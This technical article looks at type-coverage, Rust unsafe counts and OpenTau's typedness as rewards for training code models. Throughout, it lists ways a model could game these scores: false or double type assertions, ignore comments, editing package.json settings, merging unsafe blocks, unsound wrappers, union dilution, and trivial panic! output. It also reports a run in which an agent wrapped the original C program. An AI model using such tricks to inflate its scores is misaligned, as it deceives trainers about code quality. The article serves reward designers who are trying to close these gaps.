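TypeScript lets a program assign an `any` value to a variable of almost any type, so a plain annotation such as `const items: Item[] = JSON.parse(text)` needs no assertion, and the tool doesn't flag it. By the same logic, the exemption for harmless assertions should also cover a single `JSON.parse(text) as Item[]`. The tool therefore penalizes only the double assertion, which looks more suspicious to a human reader than the other two.

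The lint rules miss the opposite case. `no-unsafe-assignment` reports the plain annotation, because an `any` goes into a variable, but not the double assertion, because the value is no longer an `any` when the program assigns it. A reward that used both the rule and the strict coverage figure would catch both versions.

The last row of the table is the only version that notices wrong data:

```ts
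function total(text: string): number {
  const items: unknown = JSON.parse(text);
  if (!Array.isArray(items)) {
    throw new Error("not a list");
  }
  let sum = 0;
  for (const item of items) {
    const price: unknown = item.price;
    if (typeof price !== "number") {
      throw new Error("price is not a number");
    }
    sum += price;
  }
  return sum;
}
```

This version contains no explicit `any` and no assertion, yet it scores 81% in strict mode, well below the three versions with an interface. The score is low because of an oddity in how TypeScript's library types `Array.isArray`. Once that check confirms that an `unknown` value is an array, the compiler treats the value as `any[]`, so `item` is an `any` again. Copying the array into a variable of type `unknown[]` and testing each item before reading its price brings coverage back to 100% or close to it. But a model trained on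 the score would find the false annotation first because it is much shorter.

### Closing the gaps

A small library called ts-reset removes the part of the problem that comes from `JSON.parse`. According to typescript-eslint, it changes the declarations of `JSON.parse` and a few similar functions so that they return `unknown`. The plain annotation then fails to compile, so the model has to test the data or write an assertion. Strict mode counts an assertion from `unknown` to `Item[]` because it does not qualify for the exemption, but the penalty is small, the same as for one stray `any`.

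A designer can change how much the reward penalizes each kind of uncovered item, because type-coverage reports the position and kind of each one. The five kinds are a plain `any`, a type that contains `any`, the two forms of type assertion, and a non-null assertion. The reward could, for example, penalize a type assertion ten times as much as a plain `any`, because one assertion can hide ten `any`s. It could also penalize each item and ignore the coverage ratio, which would address dilution too.

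Comments are another way to raise the score. `// type-coverage:ignore-next-line` makes the tool ignore any `any` on the following line. In the first version of the file, two such comments, one above the loop and one inside it, raise normal coverage from 77% to 100%. Strict mode reports these comments only when they suppress no `any`, so the ones that raise the score go unreported. A `// @ts-ignore` comment does not affect coverage unless it changes a type. If a program declares `const n: number = text` under such a comment, `n` is counted as a number and `text` as a string, so both are covered.

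The tool reads its settings from `package.json`, which lists the packages a JavaScript project uses. An agent often has good reason to edit this file, but it could also add `"ignoreFiles"` to exclude a badly typed file, or `"ignoreAsAssertion": true` to stop strict mode from counting the usual kind of assertion. A trainer should therefore call the tool from outside the project, with fixed settings.

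Raising the figure with an assertion was once official advice. In older versions of TypeScript every caught error was an `any`, and the tool's documentation recommends this pattern for the highest coverage:

```ts
} catch (anyErr) {
  const err = <Error> anyErr
}
```

The assertion is false whenever a program throws something other than an `Error`, which JavaScript allows. The strict mode of *type-coverage* began to count assertions in June 2020, about two years after the tool's first release, according to its changelog. The compiler's strict mode now gives caught errors the type `unknown`, so the workaround is no longer needed.

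The type-coverage tool needs access to the compiler's internals through a programming interface that TypeScript 7.0 does not have. Microsoft rewrote the compiler for that release and made it roughly ten times faster. Checking and building the code editor VS Code now takes 10.6 seconds instead of 125.7. For tools that depend on the old interface, including typescript-eslint, Microsoft publishes a package that keeps version 6.0 available next to 7.0. In *Announcing TypeScript 7.1 Beta*, Rosenwasser (2026) announced a preview of a new interface that differs from the old one, so developers will have to adapt their tools. The latest release in type-coverage's changelog dates from October 2024.

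For now, a trainer could check every program with the faster 7.0 compiler and run 6.0 only on those that pass. The results should agree, since Microsoft designed 7.0 to accept practically the same code as 6.0. The 7.0 compiler divides its work among several checkers, and in rare cases the number of checkers can change the outcome. That number should stay the same throughout training, or identical programs might get different rewards.

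### What coding agents write

This matters mainly if coding agents use `any` often. *Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Lee, Ul Hassan and Hindle, 2026) compared pull requests from five agents with those from human developers. A pull request is a proposed change to a shared codebase, which its maintainers can accept or reject. The pull requests came from AIDev, a public dataset, as it stood in October 2025.

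The researchers selected type-related changes in two stages. First, they used regular expressions (text-search patterns) to find type-related words and syntax in changes to TypeScript files. Then they used one copy of the language model GPT-4o to classify whether each remaining pull request was really about types, and a second copy to review the classification.

| | Agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|
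| Pull requests at the start | 33,596 | 5,080 |
| After the text patterns | 1,083 | 655 |
| After the language model | 545 | 269 |

In the final sample, agents added `any` 2.16 times per pull request on average and humans 0.24 times, a ratio of nine to one. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁷), but its standardised size is small (Cohen's d = 0.32). Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, so if Lee and colleagues calculated it in the usual way, the standard deviation is about 6. With an average near 2, that implies a lopsided distribution, in which many agent pull requests add few or no uses of `any` and a minority, which a reward designer would want to examine, add a great many.

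The agents also differed from one another:

| Author | `any` added for each one removed | Distinct advanced type features | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | more than 1 | 6.74 | 50.0% |
| Cursor | 2.46 | 5.96 | 50.6% |
| Devin | more than 1 | 5.79 | 42.4% |
| Copilot | less than 1 | 5.57 | 33.0% |
| OpenAI Codex | 2.34 | 5.50 | 60.3% |
| Humans | not reported | 2.66 | 25.3% |

Copilot removed more uses of `any` than it added, so not all agents share the habit. The third column gives the average number of different advanced features per pull request, and the gap between agents and humans is large (d = 1.45). Some of these features make code safer, but they also include type assertions and non-null marks, which agents used more often than humans did. A penalty on `any` alone would therefore miss two other ways to bypass type checks that agents already use.

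It is hard to tell how far these numbers reflect a difference in style, because the study reports counts per pull request without adjusting for the size of the change. If agents typically submit longer changes, they will add more of everything, including distinct features. Length would have to differ enormously to explain a nine-to-one ratio by itself, but it could explain a good part of it. Uses of `any` per hundred added lines would have been a better measure.

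The tasks may differ too, as the researchers acknowledge. Someone who asks an agent to build a new feature on top of an untyped library will get more `any` than someone who asks for a corrected return type. The two groups of pull requests may not have been alike, since 5.3% of the human ones passed the filtering and only 1.6% of the agents' did. Agents may have worked less often on types or in TypeScript, or they may have described their work in different words.

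On 50 pull requests that two of the researchers labelled by hand, the text patterns found 85% of the relevant ones and were right in 74% of cases. The language model made no mistakes, but with a sample of that size, its true error rate could still be around 6%. Text patterns also cannot follow types through a program, so they find a written-out `any` but miss one that comes from `JSON.parse`. They give each `any` the same weight, even though some affect much more of the code than others. According to the documentation of *any-map*, a tool that traces how `any` spreads, the three most influential sources accounted for 5% to 80% of the total, depending on the codebase.

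In the study, maintainers accepted 45.8% of the agents' type-related pull requests but only 25.3% of the humans'. Lee and colleagues suggest that reviewers may be letting weak typing through, though they advise caution. The rejection rates suggest instead that reviewers were much harder on the agents. Maintainers rejected 42.6% of the agents' pull requests and just 2.6% of the humans'. The other 72% of the humans' pull requests were neither accepted nor rejected, presumably because they were still open. Among pull requests with a decision, maintainers accepted about 52% of the agents' and 91% of the humans'.

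Even so, reviewers' approval looks like a poor substitute for a typing score. Codex had the highest acceptance rate of the five agents but the second-worst ratio of added to removed `any`, while Copilot, which reduced the use of `any`, had the lowest acceptance rate. Five agents with different tasks are too few for a firm conclusion, but nothing in these figures suggests that rewarding a model for accepted pull requests would teach it to avoid `any`.

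Lee and colleagues conclude that agents put successful compilation ahead of sound types, but their data shows only what agents wrote, not why. The pattern could come from training that rewarded clean compilation, imitation of the `any`-filled code on public websites, or users who asked for quick results. The study did not examine what users had asked for. To show that a reward causes the habit, researchers would have to train the same model with and without that reward and compare the code. The agents in the sample are at least a year old, and newer models may behave differently.

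### Whether less any means better code

A penalty on `any` makes sense only if code with less of it is better. Before coding agents were common, Bogner and Merkel (2022) looked for a connection between `any` and code quality in *To Type or Not to Type?*. They collected 604 applications from GitHub, 299 in JavaScript and 305 in TypeScript, totalling more than 16 million lines of code. For the TypeScript projects, they counted uses of `any` with the lint rule `no-explicit-any` and divided by the number of lines. The comparison of agents and humans did not make this adjustment.

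They then compared this frequency with four measures of quality:

- code smells per line, which are patterns that an automatic analyser associates with poor maintainability;
- cognitive complexity per line, an estimate of how hard the code is to follow;
- the average time for which bug reports stayed open;
- the share of commits (recorded changes) that fixed a bug.

Projects with more `any` did worse on the first three measures. The correlations were weak, between 0.17 and 0.26 on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means the two rankings match perfectly. Bogner and Merkel found no significant link between `any` use and the share of bug fixes.

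In the same study, TypeScript projects had about half as many code smells per line as JavaScript projects, but 21% of their commits fixed bugs, compared with 13% for JavaScript. This doesn't show that types cause bugs. The researchers identified bug fixes by the words "bug" and "fix" in commit descriptions, so a team that looks for faults and labels its repairs carefully will seem to have buggier code than a careless one. TypeScript projects may also be more complex. The result for `any` has similar weaknesses. Counting bug-fix commits could easily miss a real effect on bugs, and the correlations with the other three measures could come from experienced teams that both avoid `any` and write tidier code.

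Bogner and Merkel recount an experiment that gives more direct evidence. Gao and colleagues took 400 bugs from JavaScript projects and investigated whether static type checking could have prevented them. TypeScript would have caught 60, or 15%. Types therefore prevent some bugs, but a model could eliminate every `any` from its code and still make most of the mistakes that programmers make. If these results carry over to generated code, a typing penalty would mainly make programs easier to maintain, and their correctness would still depend mostly on the tests.

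## Rust: counting unsafe blocks in code translated from C

Unverified code is easier to count in Rust than in Python or TypeScript because programmers must write `unsafe` wherever they go beyond what the compiler can verify. Researchers who build C-to-Rust translators routinely count these places, using several units.

### What an unsafe block permits

The five operations that the keyword allows are, according to Rust's textbook:

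- following a raw pointer, which is a bare memory address that may be invalid;
- calling a function whose signature contains `unsafe`;
- reading or changing a global variable that the program can modify;
- reading a field of a union, a piece of memory that can hold values of different types;
- implementing an unsafe trait, a set of functions with conditions that the compiler can't check.

The Rust Project's official reference, *Unsafety*, adds a few rarer cases, such as certain attributes. If a program gets one of these operations wrong, for example by following a pointer to freed memory, its behaviour is undefined, so it may crash, leak data or seem to work.

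Rust still forbids holding a read-only reference and a writable reference to the same value at the same time inside an unsafe block. In *You can't turn off the borrow checker in Rust*, Klabnik (2018) moves the lines of a short program that break this rule into an unsafe block, and the compiler still rejects them. Raw pointers are exempt from the rule. Dereferencing a raw pointer requires `unsafe`, but creating one does not, so the mistake behind a bad pointer can lie outside every unsafe block.

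### Why researchers count unsafe code

C has no comparable checks. *Towards Reliable C-to-Rust Translation with Rule-Guided Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that memory errors in C and C++ account for about 70% of the vulnerabilities in large codebases such as Android and Microsoft's products. Rewriting such code in Rust by hand is slow, so there is a lot of interest in automating it.

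The best-known tool, C2Rust, follows fixed rules, keeps the structure of the C program and turns every C pointer into a raw Rust pointer. Sim, Cho and colleagues (2026) explain in *ENCRUST* that the output is no safer than the original C. But it usually compiles and behaves like the original. In *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust*, Wang, Paulsen and colleagues (2026) ran C2Rust on the text-processing program awk. It turned 6,332 lines of C into 28,215 lines of Rust with 2,327 raw-pointer declarations, and the result passed all 279 test files. A reward based only on compiling and passing tests would therefore give C2Rust full marks on awk and fail to distinguish its output from a translation with less unsafe code.

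### What to count

| Unit | What it counts | One way to lower it without safer code |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe blocks | `unsafe { ... }` regions | merge neighbouring blocks |
| Unsafe lines | source lines inside those blocks | put several statements on one line |
| Unsafe functions | functions declared as `unsafe fn` | delete the keyword and put the body in a block |
| Raw-pointer dereferences | expressions such as `*p` | write `p.read()` |
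| Unsafe calls | function calls inside unsafe blocks | write `*p` in place of `p.read()` |
| Unsafe casts | conversions such as `transmute`, which reinterprets the bytes of a value as another type | read the bytes through a union |
| Unsafe rate | share of programs with any unsafe code | move the unsafe code into a separate library |

Suppose a program resets five counters that belong to a C library, and `reads`, `writes` and so on are raw pointers to them:

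```rust
unsafe { *reads = 0; }
println!("reads reset");
unsafe { *writes = 0; }
println!("writes reset");
unsafe { *errors = 0; }
println!("errors reset");
unsafe { *retries = 0; }
println!("retries reset");
unsafe { *timeouts = 0; }
```

A model that pays for every block can merge them:

```rust
unsafe {
    *reads = 0;
    println!("reads reset");
    *writes = 0;
    println!("writes reset");
    *errors = 0;
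    println!("errors reset");
    *retries = 0;
    println!("retries reset");
    *timeouts = 0;
}
```

The number of unsafe blocks falls from five to one, while the number of lines inside them rises from five to nine. Both versions contain five dereferences and do the same thing. The first version is better style. Rust's textbook recommends small blocks because they leave less code to search when there is a memory bug. In the merged version, someone could also add a sixth unsafe operation between the others without causing a compiler error.

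A penalty per line favours the first version, but a model could reduce the penalty further by writing all five assignments in one block on a single line, though an automatic formatter would undo that. Counting only blocks, or only the lines inside them, also misses unsafe operations in the body of an `unsafe fn`, which can perform them without a block.

Sim and colleagues report separate counts of pointer declarations, dereferences, unsafe lines, casts and calls. They argue that any one of these would mislead on its own, because a translator can remove unsafe blocks and leave the raw-pointer declarations in place. The total number of unsafe operations is probably the best basis for a reward, because reformatting the code or replacing `*p` with `p.read()` doesn't change it.

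### Cosmetic and sound wrappers

None of these units solves the next problem. Rust allows a function with an ordinary, safe signature to contain an unsafe block:

```rust
fn byte_at(data: &[u8], i: usize) -> u8 {
    unsafe { *data.as_ptr().add(i) }
}
```

The function takes a list of bytes and a position, and reads memory at that position without checking that it lies within the list. The call `byte_at(&[7, 8, 9], 5000)` compiles without the word `unsafe`, then reads memory far outside the list or crashes. The function is a cosmetic wrapper, and its nearest equivalent in TypeScript is a false type assertion. If a translated program reads bytes through raw pointers in 50 unsafe blocks, a model can replace them all with calls to `byte_at`, which contains one unsafe block. This reduces the count from 50 to one but leaves the program as dangerous as before.

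A sound wrapper checks its preconditions:

```rust
fn byte_at(data: &[u8], i: usize) -> Option<u8> {
    if i < data.len() {
        unsafe { Some(*data.as_ptr().add(i)) }
    } else {
        None
    }
}
```

A function is sound if safe code cannot cause undefined behaviour by calling it, whatever the arguments. Each version contains one unsafe block, one unsafe line and one dereference.

A counter that also examined the code inside each unsafe block would not help much, because the mistake can be in safe code outside the block. The Rust Project's *Working with Unsafe* uses almost the same function, then changes `<` to `<=` in the safe bounds check and leaves the unsafe block as it was. An index equal to the length now passes the check, and the function reads one byte past the end.

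When unsafe code relies on stored data, the mistake can be further from the unsafe block. The same page describes a growable list that records how much memory it has reserved, with an added method that increases the recorded figure without reserving more memory. The method contains no unsafe code, but after it runs, adding items can write past the end of the reserved memory. *The Scope of Unsafe* (2016) uses a similar example to conclude that a reviewer has to read every function of such a type, even those without `unsafe`. The review can be limited to the module that defines the type, because only code in that module can access the private fields. *Pre-RFC*, a proposal for a Rust safety standard, therefore defines a module as sound if no outside use of its public safe functions can lead to undefined behaviour.

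Microsoft's *Safety Guidelines* for Rust forbid unsound wrappers without exception. Programmers who can't make a function safe must declare it `unsafe` and document how to use it properly. Declaring the unchecked `byte_at` unsafe would require an unsafe block at each of its 50 call sites. A penalty on each unsafe block would then be about 50 times as large for the version that follows the guidelines as for the unsound wrapper.

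In this small example, the standard library's `data.get(i)` does the same checked lookup without adding unsafe code to the program, so it would score better on every count in the table. Wrappers matter more where no safe equivalent exists, as with calls into a C library or the internals of a new data structure. Besides `split_at_mut`, Rust's standard library needs unsafe code for its growable list and its locks (*Mitigating False Positives in Static Memory Safety Analysis of Rust Programs*, 2026).

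### Testing wrappers for soundness

A scorer could run the wrapper in Miri, an interpreter from the Rust project that executes a program step by step and reports many kinds of undefined behaviour as they occur. Miri would catch the unchecked `byte_at` if a test called it with a position outside the list. Tests from a working C program seldom do this, so a trainer would have to generate calls with extreme arguments for every safe function that contains an unsafe block. Miri is also slow, and it cannot be used on half-translated programs because it cannot run most C code.

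Static analysers look for memory errors without running the code, but they raise many false alarms. The 2026 work on false positives uses reinforcement learning to train a filter for these warnings, with labels from experts in Rust memory safety. A reward based on the filtered warnings would penalise sound wrappers for any remaining false alarms and fail to penalise unsound ones whose warnings the filter had wrongly removed.

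Other tools assist human reviewers. *Characterizing Unsafe Code Encapsulation In Real-world Rust Systems* (2024) uses graphs to identify which functions a reviewer must read together, and it found soundness problems in Rust operating systems. *Annotating and Auditing the Safety Properties of Unsafe Rust* (2025) turns the standard library's safety comments into machine-readable tags, which cover 96.1% of the library's public unsafe functions, excluding some platform-specific ones. An accompanying tool checks that the documentation stays consistent as the code changes. This helps maintainers, but consistent documentation does not prove that a wrapper meets the documented conditions.

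### What it costs to avoid unsafe code

Rust's ownership rules suit data in which every item has one owner. In a doubly linked list, each item points to both neighbours. According to the Rust Project's *Unsafe blocks*, safe code for such a list needs reference counting, which tracks how many pointers lead to each item and frees the item when none are left. Unsafe code can avoid reference counting by storing the backward links as raw pointers.

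Programmers also avoid raw pointers by copying data instead of sharing it, or by keeping all items in one array and linking them by index. An index can go stale like a dangling pointer, though without corrupting memory. If the program deletes item 12 and puts another item in its place, an old link to 12 leads to the wrong item. The program can then produce a wrong answer even though its unsafe count is zero.

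Wang, Paulsen and colleagues used Reboot, a system of cooperating agents, to translate six interpreters (programs that run other programs) from C to Rust. None of the translations contains an `unsafe` block. In five of the six, the median test took 1.28 to 1.51 times as long as in C. Total running time rose by between 16% and 162%. Some of the slowdown may not come from avoiding `unsafe`, since the researchers did not try to optimise the Rust code. In mujs, a JavaScript interpreter, Reboot replaced the original memory manager with reference counting, which never frees objects that refer to each other in a cycle.

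In return, the translation was much more secure. The researchers put 20 known vulnerabilities back into mujs, translated it again and ran the original attack inputs. Fourteen vulnerabilities had disappeared and four had turned into less serious failures, such as a crash. The other two could still make the interpreter exhaust its stack, the memory it uses for nested function calls. Safe Rust does not prevent this. No memory corruption remained, so in this case a lower unsafe count did go with better code.

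### Translation systems from 2025 and 2026

Sim and colleagues compared four translators on seven GNU Coreutils programs, which are basic command-line tools such as `cat` and `head`. Three of the translators use a language model, GPT-4o: C2SaferRust and EvoC2Rust, both from 2025, and the researchers' own ENCRUST.

| System | Unsafe lines | Dereferences | Unsafe calls | Test scripts passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
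| C2Rust | 50,668 | 3,471 | 10,414 | 100% |
| C2SaferRust | 38,947 | 2,716 | 9,594 | 100% |
| EvoC2Rust | 26,975 | 2,385 | 6,375 | 0% |
| ENCRUST | 25,724 | 1,489 | 9,336 | 100% |

EvoC2Rust has by far the fewest unsafe calls, but its programs don't compile. ENCRUST more than halves the dereferences relative to C2Rust but reduces unsafe calls by only 10%. Unsafe calls fall less because ENCRUST splits each function into a safe inner function and a thin outer one that keeps the old raw-pointer signature, so that untranslated callers still work. It later removes the outer functions where it can, but each one that remains adds unsafe calls. In `cat`, unsafe lines fell from 5,625 to 3,407 while unsafe calls rose from 1,038 to 1,076.

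The tests run only 314 of the 1,210 functions in these programs, so the perfect test scores don't cover the other 896. Tests can also miss undefined behaviour in the code they do run. ENCRUST's first phase leaves some outer functions in place because removing them could cause undefined behaviour that neither the compiler nor the tests would detect.

Leaving code out also reduces the count. When EvoC2Rust fails to produce a function, Sim and colleagues fill the gap with C2Rust's version to keep the comparison fair. But for lil, a small library where only 23% of EvoC2Rust's functions compiled, they report 61 unsafe lines for EvoC2Rust and 5,416 for C2Rust. Either they didn't fill the gaps, or most of the output is Rust that looks safe but doesn't compile.

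Language models seldom write unsafe code in small programs. *AdaTrans* (2026) reports that 1.19% of the successfully translated programs contained unsafe code, and attributes this low rate to its method of retrieving repair templates. But a language model without those templates had a rate of 1.05% in the same comparison. Another system in the comparison put 97.94% of its lines inside unsafe blocks.

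Some systems require code to be safe instead of scoring how safe it is. The prompt in *Adversarial Agent Collaboration for Correctness Improvements of C to Safe Rust Translation* (2025) requires the agent's code to be "100% safe". *Heimdall* (2026), which translates small programs that run inside the Linux kernel, sends code back to the model whenever a safety analyser reports a serious violation. It accepts unavoidable unsafe operations if they are minimal and documented, which seems sensible for kernel code.

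Reboot also aims for no unsafe code. Its translations pass all the tests available to the agents and 62% to 92% of the tests the agents had never seen. Avoiding unsafe code sometimes forced a choice about features, as when a researcher had to decide which of one interpreter's unsafe operating-system functions to drop and which to reach through existing libraries. Either choice leaves the program's own unsafe count at zero.

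An agent can satisfy both conditions without translating anything. In one failed run, an agent asked to translate the largest interpreter in one go at first wrote a program that called the original C program, which Reboot's other agents caught. Starting another program is a safe operation in Rust, so a wrapper like this needs no unsafe code and could pass every test.

### Rewards in reinforcement learning

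None of the systems above trains its model with a penalty for `unsafe` code. Neither does TRAIL, the system described in *Translator vs. Challenger* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026). It improves a collection of written translation advice by compiling and testing examples. Two other systems use reinforcement learning, but neither includes a term for `unsafe` code in its reward.

The first is DepTrans, from Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dependency-Guided Repository-Level C-to-Rust Translation with Reinforcement Alignment*. Its reward is

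reward = 1 / (1 + compiler errors) + alignment,

where alignment is the share of tests passed or, if the code can't be run in isolation, its similarity to a reference translation. The similarity score might discourage unsafe code indirectly if the reference contains little of it. The researchers also trained a version on the compiler term alone. It learned to write trivial programs, such as a bare `panic!`, which stops with an error message. Of its translations, 97.9% compiled and none was correct. With both terms, 60.7% compiled and 43.5% were correct. An unsafe penalty would not have prevented the collapse, because `panic!` contains no unsafe code and would have scored perfectly on that too.

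The second system is Luo and colleagues' TRAVEL. Half of its reward is an execution score: the share of tests passed, or −1 if the program doesn't compile or fails them all. The other half comes from a model that scores the reasoning behind the translation. The researchers trained this model to predict values calculated from test results, which are the same for safe and unsafe code that behaves alike. Its scores could still conceivably favour safe code, because the instructions for the reasoning recommend references over raw pointers.

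They did measure unsafe code afterwards, on 100 functions from Huawei and 107 from the Linux kernel. The table compares each model after ordinary fine-tuning alone and after fine-tuning plus reinforcement learning.

| Model | Functions from | Functions with unsafe code | Unsafe lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | Huawei | 11.0% → 5.0% | 1.9% → 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | Linux | 9.3% → 10.3% | 2.2% → 1.9% |
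| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Huawei | 10.0% → 19.0% | 2.1% → 5.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Linux | 27.1% → 24.3% | 5.5% → 4.1% |
| CodeGemma 7B | Huawei | 7.0% → 3.0% | 1.2% → 0.3% |
| CodeGemma 7B | Linux | 4.7% → 8.4% | 1.7% → 1.6% |

Luo and colleagues report that TRAVEL reduces the share of functions with unsafe code by about 13 percentage points. That is an average over all the methods they compared it with, most of which only change the prompt. Compared with fine-tuning alone, reinforcement learning lowered the share in three cases and raised it in three. This is roughly as expected from a reward that doesn't depend on unsafe code, though most of the differences are only a few functions. Measured by lines instead of functions, the unsafe share fell in five of the six cases.

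The reward in *SecureCodeRL*, for Python, comes closest to a penalty for unsafe blocks. It weights correctness at 0.6 and a security score at 0.4. The security score comes from Bandit, a static analyser that looks for risky patterns. In the pilot evaluation, Bandit found no problems in any model's programs, so the security score was always 1.0 and did not distinguish between the models.

An unsafe penalty could also have nothing to penalize on programming exercises. After fine-tuning and before any reinforcement learning, both Qwen models wrote no unsafe code on 515 of these exercises. The penalty would apply more often on the Huawei and Linux functions, but Luo and colleagues had no tests for them, and without tests a model could avoid the penalty by translating every function as `panic!`.

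## OpenTau: choosing among programs by type errors, then by typedness

Most of the Rust translators counted unsafe code only after they had finished translating. OpenTau adds missing type annotations to TypeScript programs. While it works, it uses a typing score to choose among several annotated versions of the same program, but it doesn't train a model on the score.

### Why counting type errors was not enough

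In *Do Machine Learning Models Produce TypeScript Types That Type Check?*, Yee and Guha (2023) used three models to annotate 513 JavaScript packages and ran the TypeScript compiler on the results. They also counted trivial annotations (`any`, `any[]` and `Function`) and compared the models' types with human ones where these existed.

| Model | Files without errors | Trivial annotations in those files | Match with human types |
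|---|---|---|---|
| InCoder | 69.2% | about 40% | 27.3% |
| DeepTyper | 43.4% | about 60% | 32.1% |
| LambdaNet | 25.2% | about 25% | 41.5% |

The first and last columns rank the models in opposite orders. InCoder had an advantage in the first column because it annotated only function parameters, which gave it fewer chances to make a mistake. But DeepTyper also did better than LambdaNet on errors, and its share of trivial annotations was more than twice as high.

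Yee and Guha still preferred type checking to accuracy as a test, since a project moving from JavaScript to TypeScript often has no human annotations to compare with. But they lacked a metric for detecting trivial annotations. Cassano, Yee and colleagues (2023) proposed one, called typedness, in *Type Prediction With Program Decomposition and Fill-in-the-Type Training*, and built OpenTau around it.

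### How typedness works

Each uninformative type in a program adds a penalty:

| Type | Penalty |
|---|---|
| `unknown` | 1.0 |
| `any`, or no annotation | 0.5 |
| `Function` | 0.5 |
| `undefined` | 0.2 |
| `null` | 0.2 |
| everything else | 0 |

typedness = 1000 × (sum of penalties) / (number of types)

The result lies between 0 and 1000, and lower is better. Only leaf types, the innermost types in an annotation, are scored. `Array<any>` therefore scores 0.5, like a plain `any`, whereas type-coverage's normal mode counts it as typed.

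This function has four annotations:

```ts
function report(title: string, data: any, done: Function): null {
  console.log(title, data);
  done();
  return null;
}
```

The penalties are 0 for `string`, 0.5 for `any`, 0.5 for `Function` and 0.2 for `null`. They sum to 1.2, so typedness is 1000 × 1.2 / 4 = 300. Declaring `done` as `() => void`, a function that takes no arguments and returns nothing useful, lowers typedness to 175.

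### How OpenTau generates and ranks candidates

OpenTau uses SantaCoder, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, which Cassano and colleagues trained further to fill in single type annotations. With the settings they used in their evaluation, it works as follows:

1. OpenTau divides a file into a tree of code blocks, in which a nested function sits below the function that contains it.
2. It begins with the innermost blocks. The model proposes up to three types for the first gap in a block and one for each later gap, which gives up to three versions of the block.
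3. OpenTau inserts these versions into the prompts for the enclosing block and continues upwards until it has at most 400 versions of the whole file. For variables, it uses the types that the compiler infers.
4. The compiler counts the type errors in each version. OpenTau returns the version with the fewest errors and uses typedness only to break ties.

In Cassano and colleagues' example, a function called `helloGen` returns another function, which takes no arguments and returns a greeting. The model proposes two return types for `helloGen`: `() => string` and `Function`. Both versions of the file compile without errors, so OpenTau chooses between them by typedness. The file has seven annotations, and the other six are `string`. Typedness is 0 with `() => string` and 1000 × 0.5 / 7 ≈ 71 with `Function`, so OpenTau returns the first version. This is the better choice for anyone who uses the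 function, because the compiler reports an error if they try to multiply the greeting by two. It would not report one with `Function`, because calling a `Function` gives an `any`.

### Results on 744 files

Cassano and colleagues removed the type annotations from 744 TypeScript files, 77,628 lines in all, and used several configurations to put types back. "Whole file" means the model received the file as a single block.

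| Configuration | Files that type check | Typedness | Type errors per file |
|---|---|---|---|
| General TypeScript model, whole file | 32.9% | 200.7 | 4.7 |
| Annotation model, whole file | 39.9% | 200.9 | 5.2 |
| OpenTau without usage comments | 36.8% | 168.4 | 3.7 |
| OpenTau | 47.4% | 154.6 | 3.3 |

OpenTau beats the general model by 14.5 percentage points, but about half of that gain comes from training on annotations. The prompt also includes usage comments, which show the model how the rest of the file uses a function. Without them, fewer files type check than when the same model works on whole files.

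A program would get a typedness of 154.6 if 31% of its types were `any` and the rest had no penalties. The baseline's 200.7 corresponds to 40%. Part of this improvement may come from the compiler rather than the search, because the baseline ignores variable declarations, which Cassano and colleagues call equivalent to treating them as `any`.

The typedness column also covers only the files that type check, so each row describes a different set of files, which can make comparisons misleading. In a smaller experiment on 50 files, Cassano and colleagues ran the general model without the parser that normally extracts a valid type from its output. The average file had 121.2 type errors and 42.1 syntax errors. One file type checked, and its typedness was 0.0, the best possible score, although this configuration was the worst in the study.

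Giving every failed file a typedness of 1000 would correct the average. OpenTau would then score 599, the baseline 737, and the configuration with one success 980. A trainer who uses typedness in a reward needs a rule like this, because otherwise a model could improve its average by failing on the files that are hard to type.

### Typedness as a target

Changing the type of `data` in the function above shows what a model would learn if it trained on typedness. All these versions compile:

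| Type of `data` | Typedness of `report` |
|---|---|
| `unknown` | 425 |
| `any` | 300 |
| `any \| string \| number` | 200 |
| `object` | 175 |
| `Date` | 175 |

`object` gives a reader almost no information, but it carries no penalty because it isn't in the penalty table. The same is true of `Object` and `{}`, which type-coverage's strict mode counts as `any`. `Date` isn't penalized either, although nothing suggests that `data` is a date. The compiler reports an error only if other code in the file contradicts the annotation, for example by passing a list to `report`.

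The version with two extra types is an example of dilution. TypeScript treats a union that contains `any` as `any`, so adding `string` and `number` doesn't change what the compiler checks. But both are leaf types, and if the score counts them separately, as Cassano and colleagues' description suggests, they raise the number of types from four to six without adding a penalty.

OpenTau penalizes `unknown` twice as heavily as `any`, even though `unknown` is safer. Counting type errors doesn't correct this, because replacing `unknown` with `any` almost never creates an error and often removes one. A program therefore almost always ranks better with `any`. The weights make some sense for describing finished programs, since `unknown` gives as little information about a value as a type can. In a reward, `unknown` should carry a smaller penalty than `any`, and `object` and `{}` should carry about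 the same penalty as `unknown`.

`null` and `undefined` are often the correct types to include. A function that searches for a name and may find nothing should return `string | null`, which adds a penalty of 0.2. Declaring the return type as `string` adds no penalty, and a model that writes its own code could suppress the resulting type error with a non-null assertion, `found!`. OpenTau can't do this because it only adds annotations.

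### What breaking ties can prevent

Because OpenTau compares errors first, a program can't make up for an extra type error by having more precise types. If `report` receives a list somewhere in the file, the version with `Date` has one error and ranks below the version with `any`. A weighted sum, such as the one in *Reinforcement Learning from Compiler and Language Server Feedback* (2025), doesn't guarantee this, since a large enough gain in one term can offset a loss in another.

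The same rule can also favor `any`. Suppose one version of a file has 40 precise annotations and one type error, and another has `any` in all 40 places and no errors. OpenTau returns the second, with a typedness of 500, even if a programmer could fix the first version's error in a minute. If every precise version contains at least one error, typedness doesn't affect the choice between them and the `any` version.

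Sometimes the error is in the program and the annotation is right. In the shipping example from the first section, ranking by errors would select `Any`, which hides the bug, over the correct `shipping: str`. Cassano and colleagues avoided this problem in their evaluation by using only files that type checked with their original annotations, but a model that writes new code will produce many bugs.

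Typedness also has some influence before the compiler counts any errors. When the inner blocks of a program can be combined in more than 400 ways, OpenTau sorts the combinations by typedness and samples 400 of them, with weights that strongly favour the top of the list. The sampling can therefore drop a vague but correct type in favour of a precise but wrong one before the compiler has checked either.

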